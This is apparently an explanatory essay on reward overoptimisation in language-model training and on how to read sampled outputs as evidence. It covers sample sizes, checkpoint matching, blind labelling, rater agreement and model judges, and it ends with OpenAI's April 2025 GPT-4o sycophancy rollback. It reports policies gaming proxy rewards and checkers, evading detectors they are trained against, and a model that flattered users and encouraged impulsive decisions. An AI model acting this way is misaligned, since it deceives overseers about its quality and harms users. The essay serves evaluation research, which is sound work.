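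In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never completed its journey. A plot of the true reward shows a sudden drop at the network size where this behaviour appears, but only someone watching the cars would see the cause.

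More capable agents did not always do worse. In the Atari game Riverraid, where the faulty reward favoured surviving without shooting, larger agents generally flew better and scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level.

Pan and colleagues also tested whether distance from a trusted policy could identify harmful policies. In the simulation of a government's COVID response, one measure of average distance did slightly worse than guessing, while a measure of how much the distance varied over time did well. Every detector they tried did poorly on at least one task. KL distance has a similar weakness.

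These agents were far simpler than language models, so their thresholds do not apply to language models. But the study does show why Gao and colleagues' two model sizes cannot settle the question, because both could lie on the same side of a threshold even if their results agree closely.

### Different families, different loops

Models of similar size can also break down differently depending on their developer. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) generated 256,000 texts with sixteen open models from four families. They used neutral openings such as "Actually," as prompts and left out the chat template, the formatting that normally separates a user's words from a model's. They called a text degenerate if it repeated a phrase of at least ten characters five or more times in a row and the repetition made up at least 5 per cent of the text.

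By this definition 6.8 per cent of the texts were degenerate, from 1.9 per cent for DeepSeek to 10.3 per cent for Qwen. What the models repeated also differed:

| Family | Average length of repeated phrase | Degenerate texts with stock polite phrases | Other repeated material |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 143 characters | 0.6% | A maths question and answer laid out as a chat record, in one example |
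| GPT-OSS | 42 characters | 26.9% | Formatting, such as empty code blocks |
| Llama | 218 characters | 14.6% | Links to social-media accounts |
| Qwen | 250 characters | 27.8% | Chinese text, in 9.0% of cases |

The team did not optimise anything against a proxy or compare checkpoints, and leaving out the chat template probably caused much of the looping, so the percentages do not predict how these models would fail under reward-model training. The texts do show that "degenerate" can describe both an empty code block repeated to the end of the text and an endless polite farewell, and a gold model might score the two equally low. In the GPT-OSS texts, the loops began after an average of 6,922 characters, so anyone who read only the first page would have missed most of them.

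The definition covers repetition within one text. The eight "pls halp" summaries would not count as degenerate, because their pattern repeats from one summary to the next.

### The same score before and after a peak

A curve that rises and then falls reaches most of its scores twice. With the invented parameters used earlier for best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 0.75 at one nat (about 6 draws per prompt) and again at nine nats (about 22,000 draws). The selected answers might all be slightly better than the starting policy's at one nat but a mixture of excellent and terrible ones at nine.

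*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a training run in which a Qwen3 model learned to predict which of two research ideas was better and was rewarded for correct answers in the required format. Near step 24,000, the responses suddenly became much longer and the reward collapsed. The responses then shrank to nine tokens, and the reward recovered to about its earlier level. The model had stopped giving any reasoning, but the reward curve shows only a temporary drop.

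The authors call this reward hacking. The reward came from a check on the final answer, not from a learned reward model, and the short responses did about as well on that check as the long ones. They were worse only for a reader who wanted to know why the model preferred one idea.

### Why to read just before the peak

The gold score can keep rising while defects spread. Let p be the share of defective outputs, b their average quality and g the average quality of the rest. The mean is

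R = (1 − p) · g + p · b

If b stays constant, the slope of the curve is

(1 − p) · (rate at which g rises) − (g − b) · (rate at which p rises)

These two terms are equal at the peak, so if the ordinary outputs are still improving there, defects must already be spreading and may have been for some time.

The earlier best-of-n example, in which one response in a hundred was flawed but had the highest proxy score, makes this concrete.

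| n | Average quality | Share of selected responses that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 17 (the peak) | 0.55 | 16% |
| 30 | 0.45 | 26% |

Between n = 3 and n = 17, average quality more than doubles while the flawed share rises fivefold. An experimenter who picks the highest point on the curve would choose a setting where about one answer in six is flawed. Reading the outputs is most useful at or shortly before this point, where the curve gives no reason to stop. Beyond it, the falling score is already a warning, and by 250 nats the Reddit summaries were plainly unusable.

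Real policies may not behave like this. Quality could also fall because every answer gets slightly worse, or because a defect appears suddenly at the peak. One test would be to identify the common defects in a late checkpoint, then count them in the starting policy and in several checkpoints before and after the peak. The idea would gain support if those defects became more common while the gold score was still rising and the affected answers were worse than the starting policy's answers to the same prompts. It would be wrong for that training run if the defects stayed at their starting rate until the score fell.

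Response length provides some evidence that bad outputs spread gradually during training. Rafailov and colleagues cite an experiment by Park and colleagues in which DPO-trained models wrote longer and longer responses throughout training, even after their win rate stopped improving. Wang and colleagues describe a similar steady increase in length in work by Singhal and colleagues. The extra length could have been an early warning only if the added words were already making answers worse.

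Other faults appear suddenly or at unexpected times. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to reason about charts, reports that reward hacking usually appeared early in training. The policy earned a reward for long reasoning by repeating identical steps, and could then collapse permanently. The team reduced the problem by giving half the length reward at 100 tokens and the full reward only above a higher threshold.

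*Countdown-Code* (2026) compares three training stages on programming tasks with an automatic checker. On HumanEval, a set of coding problems outside the training environment, the hacking rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 0.03 in the base model to 0.38 after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B was still at 0.03 after supervised fine-tuning but reached 0.17 after reinforcement learning. Reading its outputs after fine-tuning would have given little warning of this rise, and measurements at three stages cannot show whether the rise was gradual. *Countdown-Code* concludes that coding-specialised and larger models were more vulnerable. These two results do not support the claim about size, because the slightly larger model had the lower final rate and came from a different generation.

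### How to line up checkpoints

Comparing outputs from two policies requires a rule for pairing their checkpoints. Matching checkpoints by training steps, KL distance or proxy score can produce different pairs.

Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Suppose a small policy reaches its gold peak after 400 steps, at 16 nats and a proxy score of 2.0. A larger policy also peaks at 16 nats, but it moves at two-thirds of the speed (measured by the square root of KL distance) and starts with a higher proxy score. With invented but plausible numbers, the small policy's checkpoint could match any of these:

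| Matched by | Larger policy's step | KL distance | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 400 | 7.1 nats | 1.6 |
| Proxy score | 529 | 12.5 nats | 2.0 |
| KL distance | 600 | 16 nats | 2.2 |

If a reader compared the policies at the same training step, the larger one would probably appear to have fewer defects, even if both developed the same defects at the same KL distance. This is because the small policy would be at its peak while the large one was still well short of its own.

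This makes recent results reported by training step hard to compare with the 2022 result. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against reward models that are text-generating language models. When the reward model generated reasoning before a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score reached the highest peak but began to fall after about 130 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run. With reward models that generated only a verdict, larger policies simply scored higher. The paper suggests that larger policies may exploit a reward model's weaknesses sooner, but says that its curves do not identify the mechanism. The 8-billion-parameter policy could also have moved further from its starting point in each step, so its peak might not look early when plotted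 against KL distance.

KL distance is the better choice for comparing the faults of two policies that have moved equally far. However, the distance for a whole response adds up over its tokens, so it depends on length. A distance of 16 nats spread over 50 tokens makes a typical token about 1.4 times as probable as it was under the starting policy. Over 400 tokens, the factor is only 1.04. Two policies at the same distance can therefore have changed their wording by very different amounts. KL distance is also unsuitable for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning.

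Matching by proxy score works better across those two methods, and it is the natural way to compare what each policy did to get the same reward. The scores must come from the same proxy, without separate rescaling for each policy. A larger policy may still have had part of its score before optimisation began, so a reader also needs the starting policies' answers. A difference that appears under only one of the three rules may reflect the choice of checkpoints more than model size.

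Several teams have already trained suitable models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies overoptimisation in the same three sizes of Pythia model on the same summarisation task, again using win rates. Huang and colleagues trained each of those sizes with four random seeds, and their checkpoints are public. Comparing summaries from different seeds at one size would show how much the faults vary by chance. A difference between sizes would be good evidence that size matters only if it were larger than that variation.

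## How to read outputs so that the reading counts as evidence

Public checkpoints make it easy to generate outputs for comparison. Most of the weaknesses in a reader's report on those outputs come from careless sampling and record-keeping, and an experimenter can largely remove them with a day or two of work. Someone may have picked the samples because they were funny. A reader who knows that an output comes from late in training expects it to be bad. Others can't check an impression such as "it sounds robotic". If these weaknesses remain, a sceptic could dismiss the report as anecdote, and most experimenters would trust a smooth score curve over a colleague's hunch.

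### How many outputs to read

If a share p of a policy's outputs have some defect, and a reader looks at n outputs drawn at random, the chance of meeting the defect at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of outputs with the defect | 20 read | 50 read | 100 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |
| 3% | 46% | 78% | 95% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 9.5% |

A reader who checks 20 outputs will more often than not miss a failure that occurs in 3 per cent of outputs, which is about the frequency of the derailed answers at Goodfire. A sample of 100 would almost always include at least one such failure, but it would usually not include a failure that occurs once in a thousand outputs.

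A reader who finds no defect in n outputs can still put an upper limit on the defect rate. At 95 per cent confidence, that limit is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p the limit is close to 3/n. Finding no defects in 100 outputs therefore rules out rates above about 3 per cent. Ruling out rates above 0.1 per cent would take reading 3,000 outputs, or 25 hours at 30 seconds each.

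Both formulas hold only if the reader recognises the defect every time. If a tired reader notices only half the cases, the chance of catching a 3 per cent defect in 100 outputs falls from 95 to 78 per cent, and a clean sample rules out only rates above 6 per cent. A larger sample does not help when the reader cannot see the error at all, as with the convincing wrong answers that misled human raters.

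The rate also depends on the prompts. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and looked for responses that looped until they reached the length limit. One model, Apertus, looped in 3.2 per cent of its responses to test prompts that were mostly about mathematics and following instructions, but in only 0.2 per cent of its responses to competitive programming and medical questions. Someone who read 50 responses would have had about an 80 per cent chance of seeing a loop in the first set and about a 10 per cent chance in the second. A report of finding no loops in 50 outputs therefore means little unless it includes the prompts.

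### Random samples and targeted samples

A random sample shows how common a defect is, but it is a slow way to find rare ones. An experimenter who has scores for every output can find suspicious outputs faster by first reading those with the largest gaps between proxy and gold scores. The outputs with the highest proxy scores are also worth reading, because an error that affects both scores may not produce a gap.

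Targeted samples need different arithmetic. Imagine 10,000 outputs, of which a reader examines 50 of the 100 with the largest gaps. Half of them repeat their first paragraph. This establishes that the failure exists and that the proxy rewards it, but it would be absurd to report that half the policy's outputs repeat themselves. If the reader then draws another 50 at random from the remaining 9,900 and finds no repeats, the estimate for all outputs is

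0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.5 per cent

The uncertainty is mostly in the second term. Finding no bad outputs in a sample of 50 is compatible with a rate of almost 6 per cent, so the overall rate could be more than ten times the estimate. Only reading more randomly chosen outputs can narrow that range.

A targeted sample can give an exact rate if the selection rule catches every case. De Negri and colleagues count a response as degenerate only if it loops until it reaches the 4,096-token limit, so they had to examine only responses that reached it. Four reviewers divided up 1,024 such responses from a test set of about 47,000. This shortcut depends on their definition, under which a response that loops for a page and then stops does not count as degenerate.

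### A design for 750 outputs

Suppose an experimenter has trained policies of three sizes and saved five checkpoints of each. Sampling one response to each of the same 50 prompts from every checkpoint gives 3 × 5 × 50 = 750 outputs. A reader who spends 30 seconds on each output needs six and a quarter hours. Thirty seconds is enough for about 125 words, so this estimate suits summaries and short answers. With 500-word answers, each reader would need 25 hours.

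The checkpoints should include the starting policy and at least one from shortly before the gold score peaks, with the rule for matching them across sizes fixed in advance. The number of outputs behind each comparison then determines what a clean result can rule out:

| Outputs read | Number | Highest rate compatible with finding no defect |
|---|---|---|
| One size at one checkpoint | 50 | 6% |
| All sizes at one checkpoint | 150 | 2% |
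| One size at all checkpoints | 250 | 1.2% |
| All outputs | 750 | 0.4% |

The lower rows are too optimistic for some failures, because all 750 outputs answer the same 50 prompts. Sharing the prompts makes comparisons between policies fairer, but it limits the variety of requests. If a policy fails only on one kind of request, and that kind makes up one in 50 prompts, there is a 36 per cent chance that the set contains none, in which case every output could look fine. Reading outputs from the most important checkpoint on a separate random sample of new prompts would cover a wider variety of requests.

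Fifty outputs per checkpoint are enough to detect large changes. If a defect rises from 2 to 20 per cent, the reader will see about one case at the earlier checkpoint and ten at the later, a difference of about three standard errors. A rise from 4 to 10 per cent is only about 1.2 standard errors, so the experimenter would have to pool outputs across sizes or read more of them.

A program should shuffle the outputs and label each one with only a code number, so that the reader does not know which policy or checkpoint wrote it. The reader may still be able to tell from the text, since a summary containing "pls halp", for example, is clearly not the starting policy's work. To test for this, the reader can try to identify the checkpoint behind each of a hundred outputs after finishing the other judgements. With five checkpoints, random guessing is right 20 per cent of the time. A much higher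 score would mean that the text differs visibly between checkpoints and that the reader's expectations could have affected the other judgements.

### Measuring agreement

A second reader should label the same outputs independently. Raw agreement is a poor measure when defects are uncommon. If two readers each flag 5 outputs out of 50 and have only one of them in common, they agree on 42 of the 50, or 84 per cent. But two people who flagged a tenth of the outputs at random would agree on 82 per cent, mostly because they would both leave the same outputs unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

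κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so these readers are not identifying the same defect.

Agreement between readers can be low in practice. In *SAGA*, Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026) trained models to write more grammatical Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian, using a reward that came mainly from a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure. They then showed native speakers pairs of continuations, one from before training and one from after, in random order. The Danish speakers preferred the trained model in 69 per cent of judgements that were not ties, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa that works with more than two raters, was only 0.12.

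The team concludes that the overall preference is more reliable than any individual judgement. This is fair, because random disagreements tend to cancel across 132 judgements. But averaging doesn't show whether a particular output is defective. For that, an agreement of 0.12 means the readers need a clearer definition of a defect.

It also helps to ask what the readers noticed, because an overall preference doesn't show which quality they preferred. In Icelandic, native speakers preferred the trained model in 80 per cent of judgements, excluding ties, but on a five-point scale they rated its fluency 0.51 higher and its grammaticality only 0.01 higher. They apparently preferred its text for something other than grammaticality, the feature that the parser had rewarded.

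### Reading the outputs in sets

After judging the outputs one at a time, the readers should look at them again in groups. Repeated openings and stock phrases are much easier to see when the 50 outputs from one checkpoint are on a single page, still labelled only by a code. Readers can recognise a pattern only if it occurs at least twice. If 3 per cent of outputs share a phrase, a set of 50 has a 78 per cent chance of containing it at least once but only a 44 per cent chance of containing it at least twice. If 10 per cent share it, the chance of it occurring at least twice is 97 per cent.

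Another useful arrangement puts all 15 answers to one prompt side by side, which makes a gradual increase in length easy to see.

Publishing the full set lets other people look for patterns the readers missed. At 125 words each, the 750 outputs come to about 94,000 words, which is easy to post online. The experimenters should include the prompts, the random seed, the definitions and both readers' labels. Examples chosen because they are interesting belong in a separate file, with the rule used to select them. Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues print several instructive pairs, including a Danish continuation that drifts into Swedish, but say only that the examples come from their evaluation pairs or the outputs used to build them.

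### From first notice to a count

When a reader notices that several answers begin by restating the question, the next step is to write a definition that covers borderline cases. It should settle whether a short echo of the question counts or only a full sentence does, and whether a restatement is acceptable if the question was ambiguous.

"Detection Is Not Early Warning" gives a definition of looping that is worth imitating. It excludes repetition that the user requested and systematic work such as checking one candidate number after another. In difficult cases, repetition counts as legitimate if deleting every occurrence except the first would remove information needed for the task.

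Both readers should then apply the definition to new outputs. The first 750 are unsuitable because the pattern was first noticed in them. Someone watching for hundreds of possible oddities will find a few that become more common during training purely by chance, and counting them again in the same outputs would show the same chance increase. The new sample should also include outputs from the starting policy, which may already have shown the pattern.

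Once the readers agree, an automatic detector can count the defect in far more outputs than they could read. Its errors affect the count in a predictable way. Let s be the share of real cases that the detector flags, a the share of sound outputs that it flags by mistake, and f the share of all outputs that it flags. Then f = s·p + a·(1 − p), which gives

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

If a detector that catches 90 per cent of bad outputs and wrongly flags 2 per cent of good ones flags 5 per cent of all outputs, the true rate of bad outputs is about 3.4 per cent. When defects are rare, most flags are false alarms. At a true rate of 0.1 per cent, the same detector would flag 2.1 per cent of outputs, and only about one in 23 of those would be bad. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the flagged outputs to estimate the false alarms and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate the misses.

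### Language models as readers

A language model can act as the detector, and for loops the published results look excellent. De Negri and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, the prompt and the full response, and asked it whether the response had degenerated and where the loop began. Human reviewers then checked the verdicts:

| Model that wrote the responses | Verdicts of degeneration | Confirmed by a reviewer | Starting point of the loop left unchanged |
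|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 143 | 139 (97%) | 74% |
| Llama | 424 | 417 (98%) | 92% |
| Mistral | 450 | 444 (99%) | 87% |

However, the judge received only responses that had run to the token limit, and nearly all of those were loops. The reviewers classed 1,001 of the 1,024 responses from the three models as degenerate. A judge that labelled every response degenerate would have been right 97.8 per cent of the time, compared with 98.2 per cent for Claude. Responses that the reviewers considered healthy were harder to recognise, and Claude identified only six of the 23. The reviewers' notes describe most of its mistakes as lists or searches that were still doing useful work, which it had been instructed not to flag.

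Only one reviewer read each response, and reviewers could also see the judge's verdict and reasons before deciding. Seeing these probably made them more inclined to agree with the judge, but measuring how much would require a set of responses labelled blind. The results support using the judge to count loops among very long responses. They are much weaker evidence that it can distinguish a loop from a tedious but useful calculation.

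Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Matters*, used three model judges to assess a language model that had lost its ability to write after being trained as a search tool. All three classed almost 100 per cent of its outputs as degenerate. After retraining, they put the rate at 2.8, 2.8 and 3.9 per cent, and a simple measure of repeated four-token sequences fell from 99.4 to 3.3 per cent. When a defect is this obvious, the choice of judge hardly matters, and counting repeats works nearly as well.

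The judges agreed less about the quality of fluent text. When they rated short passages of reasoning from 1 to 5, one judge put the team's smaller model 0.77 points ahead of a rival system, and another only 0.05. In the SAGA experiments, two model judges compared the same 25 pairs of Icelandic continuations. Excluding ties, Anthropic's Fable 5 preferred the trained model in 83 per cent of cases and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54 per cent, so using just one of these judges would have suggested either a large advantage or a slight one.

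### Why detectors miss new faults

A detector can count only the defects that someone defined for it. Gong and colleagues describe a model that was asked about coral reefs and wrote about the Coral Reef Casino. A loop detector would correctly pass this text, which does not loop. To measure such failures, the team had to build a separate test of whether the generated text helped to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. On that test, the smaller model was right 51.3 per cent of the time after it had relearned to write fluently, little better than chance. Further training with a reward for relevance raised this to 64 per cent.

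Fakharzadehjahromy and colleagues run three automatic checks on every trained model and flag it if any of them fires:

| Check | Condition for a flag |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between parsers | The share of sentences that the reward parser accepts exceeds the quality score from Stanza, an independent parser, by more than 0.20 |
| Loss of variety | The share of distinct words within a moving 20-word window falls by more than 0.10 from the base model |
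| Repetition | More than 15 per cent of four-word sequences are repeats |

In Danish, these checks caught a model trained with pass-or-fail rewards and another whose reward left out the measure of word variety. In Icelandic, the first check was useless because the Icelandic version of Stanza was trained on texts from the tenth to eighteenth centuries, so even the untrained base model had a gap of 0.465. The team replaced the threshold with a rule that flags a model if it does better than the base model on the reward parser but worse on Stanza.

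That rule is sensitive to small changes. One of the flagged models had a Stanza success rate of 74.8 per cent, compared with 75.8 for the base model, a difference of four continuations out of 400, which is well within sampling error. SAGA's second round of Icelandic training also meets the condition, with reward-parser success up from 70.4 to 85.4 per cent and Stanza success down to 72.0, but the paper does not flag it. The checks are still an easy way to decide which models' outputs to read first, though none of them would detect a fluent, varied and grammatical answer that was false.

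### When the detector becomes part of the reward

Adding a good detector to the reward sometimes lets training remove the defect. SAGA's reward includes word variety as well as grammar. Leaving word variety out of the Danish reward made the model worse at predicting ordinary Danish text and widened the gap between the two parsers from 0.10 to 0.22.

A detector stops being an independent check once a policy is trained against it. Suppose 10 per cent of a policy's outputs have defects and the detector flags four-fifths of those, so the measured rate is 8 per cent. After training against the detector, the measured rate falls to zero. The policy may have stopped producing the defects that the detector flags, which would leave a true rate of 2 per cent, or it may have replaced them with versions that the detector misses, which would leave the true rate at 10 per cent. The measured rate is zero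 either way, so someone has to read new outputs to find out which happened.

SAGA's measure of variety has an obvious gap of this kind. If a policy repeated one 25-word sentence forever, and no word occurred twice in that sentence, every 20-word window would contain 20 different words and get the maximum score. The check for repeated four-word sequences would easily catch this, and it can do so reliably because the team kept it out of the reward.

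Using a detector to choose between models is a milder form of the same problem. The Icelandic reward did not include Stanza's results, but the team used them to help choose the training settings and the number of rounds. The chosen model improved by 4.5 points on Stanza, while the average improvement over three runs was 3.3. Some of the difference may come from selecting a lucky run. Gong and colleagues avoided a more direct overlap by using judges and scoring models different from the one that supplied their reward. The safest arrangement is to reserve at least one detector and some human reading until training and model selection are finished.

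### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with both scores and human readers before deciding whether to release it. The company ran offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, along with safety tests. It also ran A/B tests, which recorded ratings and usage from a small group of users who tried the new model. Experienced staff talked to the model at length in what the company calls "vibe checks".

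The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off". According to OpenAI, these testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this round, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy.

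OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the model "too sycophantic and annoying".

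The cause resembles overoptimisation. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, calls the episode partly ordinary over-optimisation and suspects that a reward model trained on the ratings was too easy to exploit. This is his inference, since OpenAI published neither the reward model nor any score curves.

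The A/B tests had the same weakness as the ratings, because in both cases the person being flattered was also judging the answer. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-author of the 2022 overoptimisation paper, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and labels the response. A reader with no stake in the conversation is better placed to notice that the model has praised a terrible business plan.

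One reading of the case is that the testers were right and OpenAI should have listened to them. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks the biggest mistake was letting evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agrees, calling the release "the wrong call" and saying that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measurements.

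But a tester's sense that a model is "slightly off" is a weak reason to stop a release. Lambert points out that models often feel odd and that it can be very hard to work out why. Jessica, in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog, asks whether experts' impressions of a model's personality are stable, or informative about the risk of releasing it. She also raises the possibility of hindsight bias. People remember this warning because the release went badly, and OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well.

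Invented numbers show why this matters. Assume that one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 per cent of the faulty updates and 30 per cent of the sound ones. When they feel uneasy, the probability of a serious fault is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 23 per cent

That is more than double the starting probability and justifies another day of investigation, but most releases stopped on this basis would have been fine. If requiring testers to identify a specific fault and support it with examples reduced false alarms to 5 per cent, the probability would rise to 64 per cent.

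Testers could have investigated this quickly by writing 100 prompts in which a user proposes something unwise or seeks approval for a bad decision, then collecting answers from the old and new models. Two readers, not told which model wrote each answer, could have marked the ones that endorsed the user's mistake. A rise from 20 to 50 per cent would have been more than four standard errors, and at 30 seconds per answer each reader would have needed less than two hours. Thinking of the right prompts was harder, because someone first had to suspect that the unfamiliar tone was a form of flattery.

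Later reporting suggests that someone at OpenAI did notice the sycophancy before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which relays a New York Times investigation, describes a candidate model labelled HH that won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises the same investigation, says that the team was overruled. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Its account seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the newspaper is right, the testers had identified the problem, and the company gave more weight to the return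 rate.

There had also been warnings from individual conversations. A syndicated copy of the investigation, The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), says that in March Altman and other leaders received a run of puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. This was before the April update, so the problem may have begun with an earlier version. If so, comparing the April model with its immediate predecessor could have understated how far the behaviour had drifted.

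OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, to give spot checks more weight, and to let some volunteers try new models before release. It also said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. In these commitments, it did not specify how many testers must object or what they have to show.
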